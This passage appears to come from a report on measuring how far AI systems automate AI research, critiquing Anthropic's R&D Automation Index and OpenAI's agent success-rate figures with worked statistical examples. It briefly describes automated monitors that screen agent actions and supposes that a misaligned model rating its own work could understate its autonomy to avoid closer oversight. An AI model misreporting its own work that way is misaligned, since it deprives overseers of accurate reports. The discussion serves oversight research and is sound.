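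Long tasks can strongly affect the delegated share when hours are the unit. If the 250 delegated hours in month B included one task of 80 hours, leaving it out would lower the share from 25% to 18%. The laboratory should publish the number of tasks along with the hours. It can also draw many random samples from its list of tasks, recalculate the share each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

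Long tasks are also more likely to fail. In Anthropic's API data, Claude's success rate fell to about 50% for tasks that would take a person around 3.5 hours. If an agent spends a night on a 40-hour task and produces nothing usable, the researcher has delegated the task, but the agent hasn't replaced 40 hours of human work. A laboratory should calculate the delegated share twice, once for all attempts and once for tasks that succeeded. A growing gap between the two shares would mean people were delegating more than their agents could do.

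### Work that would not have happened without AI

Human-time equivalent also counts extra work, such as the dashboards that Anthropic's staff would not have built without AI. AI also changes how people divide their time, which a note from METR (2026) examines for the eightfold increase in code output that Anthropic reports. When AI makes coding faster, researchers may spend more of their time on it, so code output can grow by a larger factor than coding speed. The note gives the relation as M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), where M is the increase in code output, g is how many times more code people produce per hour of coding, U is the overall gain in research output, and σ measures how easily coding can substitute for other research work.

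Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and σ is 2, meaning substitution is fairly easy. Coding output can then increase eightfold if coding becomes only about 4.8 times faster per hour, because researchers also raise the share of their time spent on coding from 50% to 83%. A measure in lines or in human-time equivalent would count the whole eightfold increase, including the coding that replaced other kinds of research. If σ is 1, researchers don't shift any time, so coding must have become eight times faster. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree, so the formula is more useful for showing the problem than for correcting a published figure.

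A laboratory can handle extra work by asking a researcher, when she starts a task, whether she would have done it in the next three months without AI. She can answer "yes", "no" or "only a smaller version". For a smaller version, the laboratory would count only the hours that version would have taken. Asking at the start is better than asking afterwards, when a good result may make the task seem more necessary than it was.

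Suppose that 100 of the 250 delegated hours in month B were extra work. Without them, the delegated share is 150 of 900 hours, or 17% instead of 25%. The laboratory should publish both figures. The lower one is better for judging how far AI has taken over research that people would have done, and the higher one is better for judging oversight, because an extra experiment can mislead the team or damage a system as easily as a planned one. Agents might also run thousands of experiments that no person would have had time for. If those experiments shaped the next model, the lower figure would leave out some of the most important delegated work.

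### Choosing what to publish

The distribution, meaning the hours at each autonomy level, should come first. Readers can use it to calculate any of the other summaries with their own weights and check whether a trend depends on the weights. With six levels, it takes only six numbers a month. A separate distribution for each phase of research is better still. Massenkoff and McCrory point to work by Gans and Goldfarb suggesting that AI may affect employment in a job only once it has some part in all of the job's tasks. Something similar could be true of research, where an average might rise for years because of coding alone while people still chose every project.

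A threshold share is the best headline figure because it requires no weights and is easy to explain, but it misses changes that don't cross the threshold. If a laboratory moved half its delegated work from level 4 to level 5, the share at level 4 or above would stay the same, even though people had stopped supervising that work. Publishing the shares at or above levels 3, 4 and 5 solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published figures of this kind. Engadget reports that AI did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of the company's research, including the 26% that Claude led. More than 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, which readers could not have worked out from the 26% alone.

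An index, such as a weighted mean of the ratings, is useful for comparing many teams or months, or for testing whether delegation is related to something else. The laboratory should choose the weights before it sees the results, explain where they came from, and also report the index under at least one other reasonable set of weights. If the index rises under one set but not another, the laboratory should not claim that delegation rose.

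Weighted totals are the least suitable for tracking delegation because raw volume influences them so much. Volume does matter for oversight, however. If a laboratory's delegated share stays at 25% while its research grows from 1,000 hours a month to 4,000, people have 1,000 hours of delegated work to review instead of 250. The laboratory can show this by publishing the unweighted delegated hours next to the share.

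## Rating all research work from internal records: Anthropic's index

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that rates the company's research work on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how closely the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

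### From Slack messages to a percentage

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Such records can cover work that code repositories miss. For example, a repository shows that a training script changed, but a Slack thread may also show who suggested the change, what the researcher asked an agent to do, and who decided the result was good enough.

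Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from AL0 to AL5, then calculated the share at each level. The reports by Mint, Boston 25 News (*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*) and Ghaffary (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) all leave out how Anthropic divided its work into items, how much each item counted, which version of Claude gave the ratings and what checks people made. Their readers therefore can't tell how much the 26% figure depends on these choices.

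The index could depend heavily on how the work is divided into items. Mint reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any "measured area" of the company's research, which could mean that Anthropic gave each area a single level instead of rating every task. Suppose a laboratory has 20 areas of equal size and rates an area AL4 if AI leads more than half of its tasks. In February, AI leads 45% of the tasks in five areas and 10% in the other fifteen. By August, its share has risen to 55% in the five areas and hasn't changed in the others. The index would jump from 0% to 25%, although AI's share of all tasks rose only from about 19% to 21%. The index couldn't jump like this if Anthropic rated individual tasks.

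The result of Anthropic's index also depends on how much weight each item gets, just as the result for the invented week of 20 tasks depended on the choice of unit. If every item counts equally, an afternoon of debugging affects the result as much as a month-long project.

### What Claude does when it "leads"

At level 4, named "Leads", a human still supervises Claude's work, and a person may have chosen the task and planned the project it belongs to. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that Anthropic isn't claiming that Claude can build its successor independently. The 26% also doesn't mean that Anthropic could do the same research with 26% fewer people, or that its research is 26% faster.

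More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, leaving less than 10% at levels 0 to 2. Boston 25 News, carrying an Associated Press report, reported that about 90% of the research was done in "collaboration" with Claude, and Ghaffary wrote that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. These descriptions are easy to misread because the figure includes the 26% that Claude leads and therefore overstates collaboration in the sense of AL3.

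None of the measured work was at AL5. In Mint's description of that level, an AI system would identify a problem, determine what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. This is stricter than Epoch AI's wording, which doesn't require the AI to find the problem. Renaming a variable in 300 files at an engineer's request can be level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, but it wouldn't fit Mint's description, because the engineer identified the problem. The lack of AL5 work is still good evidence that AI hasn't taken over a whole area of research at Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out many small tasks that nobody supervised.

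Supervision at AL4 may also involve less human attention than the word suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every agent action before it runs. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed that month, or roughly 21,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These systems screen for misbehavior, and researchers can still check their own agents' results. But an autonomy level doesn't show how closely people review the work, so the index needs a separate measure of that.

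The overall share may not show differences between kinds of research. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power devoted to AI-driven research and development. If both estimates are right, the AI-driven fraction of computing was about twice as large in safety work as in other work. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, according to Business Today. The index isn't measured in computing power, but the estimates are still a reason to publish it separately for safety research.

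### When Claude rates Claude's work

The main objection to the index is that Claude rated work it had done. It might give itself too much credit, for instance by accepting an agent's confident summary of its results, or by assuming that a researcher contributed little because the thread doesn't mention her. It could also give itself too little credit if a researcher posted an agent's analysis under her own name. A misaligned model trying to avoid closer oversight would have a reason to understate its autonomy.

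According to Business Today, Anthropic accepts that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. A Korean summary of Anthropic's post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), says that outside verification of the index would require a common method and a check of the rating model by a third party or by another company's model. Park adds that outside experts joined a workshop to look for weaknesses in the proposed measures.

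This is a reasonable reply for a prototype, but another company's model would solve only part of the problem. It should remove any favoritism toward Claude. If a Slack post credited an agent with a researcher's idea, though, the post could mislead both models. Checking the ratings requires people who know what happened, or records that the rating model didn't see.

Even a fairly accurate rater can distort the share. Let t be the true share of led work, d the fraction of led work that the rater detects, and f the fraction of other work that it wrongly labels as led. The observed share is then:

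observed share = d × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the rater detects 90% of led work and wrongly labels 10% of other work as led. An observed share of 26% then implies a true share of (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 20%. The error is worse when led work is rare, because there is more of the other work to mislabel. A true share of 5% would appear as 14%, nearly three times the actual figure.

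These invented error rates can't have applied to Anthropic's February figure. If they had, the index would have shown at least 10% even if Claude had led nothing, and the formula would turn the observed 1% into a true share of minus 11%. As long as the rater is more likely to label led work as led than other work, the observed share can't be lower than f. The February figure therefore implies that Claude wrongly labeled less than 1% of the other work that month. If that rate was still below 1% in August, the true share was at least 25%.

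That is the best argument for taking the rise seriously despite the objection, but it assumes that August's work was as easy to rate as February's, which may not be true. If most of February's work was clearly assisted, Claude had few chances to mistake it for led work. By August, much more of the work could have resembled the task with the two-page brief, which is level 3 but looks like level 4. The fraction of wrong labels could then rise even if the rating model and its instructions stayed the same.

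### How many human ratings are enough

A laboratory can estimate the error rates by having people rate a sample of the same items. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 items of equal weight under the invented rates.

| | Claude rates it as led | Claude rates it as not led | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually led | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Actually not led | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

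The laboratory doesn't know the totals on the right, but it knows which label Claude gave each item. It can draw 200 items at random from those Claude rated as led and another 200 from the rest. Human raters would agree that about 138 of the first 200 were led, and would find about 5 led items that Claude missed in the second 200. The estimated true share is 0.26 × 138/200 + 0.74 × 5/200, or about 20%.

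With 400 items, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 2.4 percentage points. The sample would also give the fraction of other work that Claude wrongly labels as led, to within about 2 points. The detection rate would be less certain, to within about 8 points, because it depends on the handful of led items that Claude missed. If two people each spend twenty minutes rating every item, the check takes about 270 hours. A company with Anthropic's resources could repeat the check for every edition of the index.

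The human raters shouldn't see Claude's ratings, and at least one should come from outside the team that did the work. They should use session logs or question the researcher, since rereading the same Slack thread would only show whether they interpret it the way Claude does. The raters will also disagree with each other about borderline items, so the laboratory should publish how often they do. If two raters disagree on 10% of items, nobody can say with much confidence that Claude is wrong on 5%.

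The sample has to cover each month the laboratory wants to compare, because the error rates may change. It should also match the weights in the index. If the index weights items by hours, a few long projects could account for much of the share, so people should check all of those.

### Research that leaves few records

Correct ratings don't help if the records misrepresent the work. People are more likely to post about an agent that solved a hard problem overnight than about an ordinary day of reading papers. Agents also write many progress notes and summaries of their own work, while a researcher may decide a project's direction in a conversation that nobody writes down.

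Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 hours of research in a month, and AI leads 150 of them. All of the AI-led work is recorded, but only half of the other 850 hours are. The records then cover 575 hours, and the AI-led share calculated from them is 26% instead of 15%. Neither a better rating model nor human ratings of a sample from the same records would reveal the error.

Internal records can also understate how much work is delegated to AI. An agent that restarts failed training runs every night may do so for months without anyone mentioning it on Slack. A researcher may write a memo about an experiment without saying that an agent designed it.

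The finding that over 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above is a reason to check for missing records. It leaves less than 10% for all research in which AI played a smaller part or none, including decisions about what to study. Staff may well have started using Claude for nearly everything, but the index may also underweight work that people do by talking and thinking.

A laboratory could test this by picking a few hundred half-days at random, each for a randomly chosen employee, and asking the employee the next morning what work they did and how much of it AI did. It would then check whether each piece of work appears in the records that the rating model uses. If the records covered 95% of AI-led work and 60% of other work, the laboratory could correct the index by dividing the observed share of each type by its coverage and recalculating the percentages. An observed AI-led share of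 26% would fall to about 18%. This method relies on memory, but people can usually say the next morning whether they spent an afternoon in meetings or supervising an agent.

### When the rating model changes

Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new metrics regularly. Anthropic will probably switch to better models for the ratings as they become available, which can create a false trend, as it can with time estimates. For example, if a thread doesn't make clear who planned an experiment, a model trained on data showing how capable recent agents are may be more likely to attribute the planning to the agent.

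Since the index was new in September, Anthropic may have rated February and August with the same model. In that case, a change of model didn't affect the reported rise, although it could affect later editions. Suppose the old model gives 26% for August, while a new model gives 31% for the same records and 34% for September. Delegation appears to have risen by 8 percentage points if Anthropic compares the new September figure with the old August one, but by 3 if it uses the new model's ratings for both months. Anthropic should therefore publish both models' ratings for the month in which it switches.

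Having both models rate the same month shows that they differ, but not which is more accurate. To find that out, the laboratory needs a fixed set of items that people have rated, including many between levels 3 and 4. Each new model should rate this set before the laboratory uses that model for the index. The laboratory should also keep the set out of its models' training data and add recent items, since a model could be accurate on last year's work but not on this year's.

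### The limits of asking staff

Surveying staff would avoid having Claude rate Claude, but Anthropic's experience shows that surveys have their own problems. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on an internal survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

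METR reviewed that argument, with access to additional non-public material, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the number of respondents and the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys, meaning answers that match what people can actually do with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounts for the changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report, repeats the point about calibration.

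Small samples make it especially hard for a company to show that something isn't happening. If 20 randomly chosen researchers all say that a model can't do their job, up to about 14% of their colleagues could still think it can, at 95% confidence. Coarse questions can also hide a trend. A researcher whose work moved from level 3 to level 4 over six months would answer "no" both times if the survey asked only whether AI could replace her.

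METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. In a small survey, this can make it look as if everybody said no when one person didn't answer. Anthropic's index has the same problem when a record doesn't show who made the decisions. The laboratory should report such items as unknown and calculate the share with and without them. If 26% of the work is led by AI, 10% is unknown and the rest is not led by AI, the true share could be from 26% to 36%.

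METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, because of other evidence such as its own evaluations of Opus 4.6. But it noted that Anthropic's argument had left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. The index partly meets these recommendations, since it uses records rather than recollections and has six levels instead of the two in a simple survey question. Staff answers remain a useful check on the index if the questions are about particular tasks the respondents have just finished.

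### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their duties would include monitoring metrics such as the index. With that access, they could compare Claude's ratings with session logs, find work missing from the records and choose the sample for human rating themselves. This would be a much stronger check than asking another model to read the same documents.

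METR has already examined related evidence inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. In a broader assessment published the same day as the review, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported.

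These conclusions make a large increase in Claude's role more believable, but they don't confirm the 26% figure. A company's research can speed up because of more computing power or better ideas, not just delegation, and a model can cross a warning threshold regardless of how much of the work it leads.

Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For the index, Anthropic could let evaluators publish the error rates, the number of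 items they checked and the share of research missing from the records without revealing to competitors how to train a better model.

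## Measuring what agents finish without help: OpenAI's reports

Anthropic's index estimates who leads the research. OpenAI has instead published figures on how often its coding agents finish the tasks that staff give them and how often a person has to step in. The figures appear in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18). The most useful is the unaided success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes successfully with no intervention.

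### From a session to a success rate

OpenAI starts with the sessions in which its researchers use coding agents, such as its own Codex. It estimates how long a person would need for each task and sorts the tasks into bands, such as two to four hours or four to eight. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, looks for evidence of how each task turned out and judges whether the task succeeded. OpenAI also counts human interventions.

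Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation crashes on long math problems and to fix it. The classifier might estimate that a person would need three hours, and find that the evaluation later ran without crashing. If the researcher never corrected the agent, the task counts as an unaided success in the two-to-four-hour band. If she told the agent it was editing the wrong file, the task still counts as a success, but with one intervention. OpenAI doesn't define an intervention in the September report, so it's unclear whether answering an agent's question would be one.

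In that report, OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can change the rate a great deal. Suppose agents work on 1,000 tasks, the classifier can't determine the outcome of 300, and agents finish 322 of the other 700 without help. The published rate would be 46%. The true rate would be 32% if agents finished none of the uncertain tasks without help, and 62% if they finished all of them. Open-ended research is probably more common among the uncertain tasks than among the others, because it is harder to tell whether an analysis is right than whether a crash has stopped.

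OpenAI's chart of success rates over time also leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A minimum makes sense because a rate of 35% from 50 sessions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the rule can exclude the longest tasks, which few people delegate at first and which matter most for early warning.

In these figures, OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. A "research task" may therefore be a manager's question about a computing cluster. OpenAI also says that its usage figures cover most, but not all, use of coding agents.

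In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adjusts OpenAI's success rates upward to account for failures that aren't the agents' fault, since researchers may give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools may have errors. If 10 of every 100 tasks were impossible, a success rate of 46% would mean that agents finished 51% of the possible ones. Even with this adjustment, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate from a similar chart by Google, which covers a single period, is about nine minutes. Judging by task length alone, a laboratory that wanted to leave agents alone only where they succeed 80% of the time could therefore delegate very little.

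### The rates from March to October

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. The September report covers January to July with the earlier method, so the two series aren't directly comparable.

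The rates also vary greatly by type of task. In the table below, three figures come from OpenAI, and the two for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's breakdown by task covers August 1 to October 18.

| Kind of task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
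| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models and delivers their answers | 25% |

The top and bottom of this table differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks since March. A researcher deciding whether to leave an agent alone would learn more from the kind of task than from the overall rate. Broader categories show less of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building.

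Part of the gap may come from what counts as success. An agent that monitors a healthy training run can succeed by reporting that nothing is wrong, whereas serving code has to work with much other software under heavy use. The classifier may also overcount successes. TechRadar reports that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. If researchers found such a mistake only after the task had been classified, the task would still count as a success.

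### Successes that needed a person

In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The hours are the estimated time a human would need. Fortune (2026) incorrectly describes them as the time agents took, which may have been much shorter or longer.

The September finding is consistent with an unaided success rate of 35% because the two figures have different denominators. The finding covers only successful tasks, while the success rate covers every task with a judged outcome. The following table illustrates this with 100 invented tasks with judged outcomes.

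| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| At least one intervention | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The unaided success rate is 35%, or 35 of the 100 tasks. Of the 75 successes, 40 (53%) involved an intervention. A company could also describe the same work by reporting that agents succeeded at 75% of all the tasks, or at 70% of those in which nobody intervened.

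If u is the unaided success rate and h is the share of successes that involved an intervention, then:

overall success rate = u / (1 − h)

In the table, this is 0.35 / (1 − 0.533), or 75%. Applying the formula to OpenAI's published figures would be a mistake, because "over half" covers the months before September and uses the earlier method, while the 35% is for October and uses the updated one. If more than half of October's successes had also needed help, agents would have succeeded at over 70% of the tasks overall. But the share that needed help may have fallen since the summer.

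The unaided success rate also depends on how people supervise. Suppose the researchers in the table get busier and stop intervening in 20 of the 40 tasks that succeeded with help. If the agents complete 8 of these on their own and fail the other 12, the unaided success rate rises from 35% to 43%, but the overall success rate falls from 75% to 63%. More careful supervision can lower the unaided rate, since a researcher who corrects an agent just before it would have noticed its own mistake turns an unaided success into an aided one. A laboratory should therefore publish both rates.

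Finishing a task unaided doesn't necessarily mean the work was delegated. The agent with the two-page brief finished a level 3 task without help, while the agent that repaired the math evaluation needed two interventions on a level 4 task. A laboratory could raise its unaided success rate by writing more detailed instructions, but it would then be delegating less.

### Spending and running time

Agent use at OpenAI has grown much faster than the success rates. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference per day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI describes the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, whereas the unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

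These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not OpenAI's own costs. They can rise because staff use agents more, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also gives other reasons, namely a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much per token and changes nothing else, the dollar value of her usage doubles even though she delegates no more work than before.

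OpenAI also reports how long its agents run, measured in agent-workdays of eight hours each. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. In October, it used 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

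The figures 3.1 and 5.7 can't be compared directly, because the first is per human workday and the second is per calendar day, which includes weekends. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so running time per human workday rose by nearly 160%, not the 84% given by the unconverted figures. The same conversion turns May's figure of about 0.5 into 0.7, which fits OpenAI's September statement that until June its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked.

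Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy. An agent that works for eight hours while a researcher corrects it every ten minutes adds a full agent-workday, while one that completes the same task alone in 40 minutes adds a twelfth of one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the August figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. It is right about replacement, but the amount of work handed over is also uncertain, because running time includes both failures and successes.

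The number of agents running at once has a similar problem. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents, and over 10% had peaks of at least 16. In the September report, these peaks include subagents. A researcher can therefore reach a peak of four by making one request that an agent divides among three subagents, without coordinating the agents herself.

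### What the agents worked on

For the September report, OpenAI followed Epoch AI's task list to categorize the tokens its researchers' coding agents used. Token use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, but technical help and the monitoring of runs also grew notably over the period. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the tokens the agents wrote.

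Other records also suggest that agents are giving more technical help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions moved. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This is better evidence of research automation than token counts alone, because it suggests that agents took over work that colleagues used to do.

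However, token counts are a poor measure of planning. An agent may write 200,000 tokens while debugging a data loader, and only 300 when suggesting which of two training methods deserves a large experiment. The suggestion could affect the next model more than the debugging does. Even if agents began to make many such suggestions, planning could still be a tiny fraction of all tokens.

OpenAI's interviews for the November report suggest this may have started. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked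 well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behavior) and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

These are recollections about a selection of ideas. People may remember their own contributions better than an agent's, or forget who first suggested something in a long conversation. Still, the interviews show a change that the token figures and success rates would not. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lacked research judgment and produced "AI slop".

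OpenAI also asked staff how much they valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical. The answers also don't show how much work was delegated, because a researcher can find an agent extremely useful while directing every step.

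Human effort can grow alongside agent use. OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and transfers from other areas. EconoTimes notes that the tally is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their time. A laboratory that compared such a tally with delegated hours in each area could see whether agents were adding to people's work there or taking it over.

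### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement since March. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

The invented example below uses three of the success rates from OpenAI's breakdown and keeps them the same in both months. Only the mix of 100 tasks changes.

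| Kind of task | Unaided success rate, both months | Tasks in month 1 | Tasks in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 10 | 50 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 40 | 30 |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | 50 | 20 |
| Overall unaided success rate | | 34% | 55% |

Although agents haven't improved at anything, the overall rate rises by about 21 percentage points because researchers have given them more of the work they were already good at.

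A laboratory can correct for this by using the same mix in every month. Let r_k be the unaided success rate for tasks of kind k in a given month, and let m_k be that kind's share in a fixed mix. The corrected rate is:

fixed-mix rate = Σ m_k × r_k

The corrected rate is 34% in both months using month 1's mix, and 55% in both months using month 2's mix. Either way, it correctly shows no improvement.

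In practice, the agents and the mix will both change. Suppose the success rates in month 1 were 60%, 20% and 10%, and rose to those in the table by month 2. The overall rate would then go from 19% to 55%, an increase of 36 points. The corrected rate rises by about 15 points with month 1's mix and 17 with month 2's. Better agents therefore account for a little under half of the increase. The laboratory should publish the result for both mixes, since neither mix is the only correct choice.

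A change in the mix can also hide an improvement. If the two mixes in the table came in the opposite order and every success rate rose by 10 points, the overall rate would fall from 55% to 44%. This could happen when researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

There is evidence that the mix of tasks became harder in some ways and easier in others. In September, OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' analysis of Codex use, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found a similar trend among individual users. The share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But technical help and monitoring, which have the highest published success rates, were among the categories that grew notably at OpenAI between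 January and August, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% plausibly came from the change in mix. It isn't possible to tell how much from the published figures, because the token categories include tasks of every length.

A fixed mix doesn't correct for changes within a category. Researchers might learn to give agents only the simplest monitoring jobs and keep the difficult ones for themselves. Dividing the categories more finely helps, but soon leaves too few tasks in each to calculate a reliable rate. New kinds of task also have no earlier rate for comparison.

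A better check is to repeat old tasks. The laboratory could save a random sample of March's requests, with the code and data as they were at the time, and give them to October's agents. The agents would work unsupervised, since the aim is to measure what they can finish without help. The laboratory would have to keep the tasks and their solutions out of the agents' training data and judge both sets of results with the same classifier. It would then know how much agents had improved at March's tasks, but not how well they would do on the kinds of task researchers started delegating later.

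Even a corrected success rate covers only the tasks that people give to agents, so it can rise while agents do less of the research. Suppose staff have 1,000 tasks a month, become more selective, and give agents 200 of them instead of 500. The success rate could double from 23% to 46% while the share of all tasks that agents finish without help falls from about 12% to 9%.

The growth in agent use makes such a decline unlikely at OpenAI, but the success rate alone can't rule it out. Anthropic's index is a share of the company's research work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that this share is weighted by human working time. OpenAI could publish a similar share by estimating how long humans would take to do the tasks that agents finished without help, and dividing that by how long they would take to do all its research,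 including work done without agents.

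## Testing whether the measure tracks research automation better than raw volume

Autonomy ratings take far more work to produce than a count of tokens or lines, so a laboratory needs a reason to think they are more informative. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some observers see the growing role of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way. Whether that inference is sound could depend on which usage metric it relies on.

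### What a better measure would have to do

A measure that tracks research automation better than raw volume should distinguish periods with similar raw volume but different levels of automation. It should also agree with independent evidence of what AI does alone and help predict later change.

Separating periods is the easiest requirement to meet, because an autonomy-weighted measure distinguishes periods with the same volume of AI work but different levels of delegation. In the invented months A and B, the laboratory did 1,000 hours of AI work each month, but the delegated share rose from 10% to 25%. The rise is informative only if evidence other than the ratings also shows that people did less of the work. The fall in requests for technical help on OpenAI's internal channel is such evidence, because counting posts doesn't require rating autonomy.

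Agreement with independent evidence counts only if that evidence comes from records the raters didn't use.

Prediction is the hardest to establish, because almost every figure about AI use is rising. Anthropic has published its index for only two months, February and August 2026, and any two series that rise between two dates are perfectly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

A measure can also track research automation well but research acceleration poorly. Agents might lead half of a laboratory's research but spend most of their time waiting for computing power, so the work gets done no sooner.

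### How much room each figure has to rise

The first argument for weighting is that code shares can run out of room to grow. Once AI writes 80% of a company's merged code, that share can grow by at most a quarter, however much the research changes, whereas a 26% share of work led by AI can still almost quadruple.

Part of this problem comes from using percentages. The ratio of AI-written lines to other lines is 4 to 1 at 80%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 19 to 1 at 95%, and in principle it has no upper limit. But as the ratio rises, it depends more and more on the few remaining lines, which at Anthropic include code that other software generates automatically. If such code makes up 5 of every 100 lines, the ratio can't exceed 19 to 1 even after people stop writing code.

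Token counts have no ceiling either. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that its agents' internal token use grew about 22-fold in six months. The share of research computing used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI added that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own". These figures clearly distinguish the start of the period from the end, but longer agent runs alone could have raised them.

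A share measured on a graded scale can also get too close to 100% to show further change. More than 90% of Anthropic's measured research was already at level 3 or above in August, so that share is about as close to its ceiling as the code share is. With a graded scale, though, a laboratory can switch to tracking a higher level. When the share at level 4 or above nears 100%, the share at level 5 will still show whether people are giving up supervision.

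### Much more code, slightly more software

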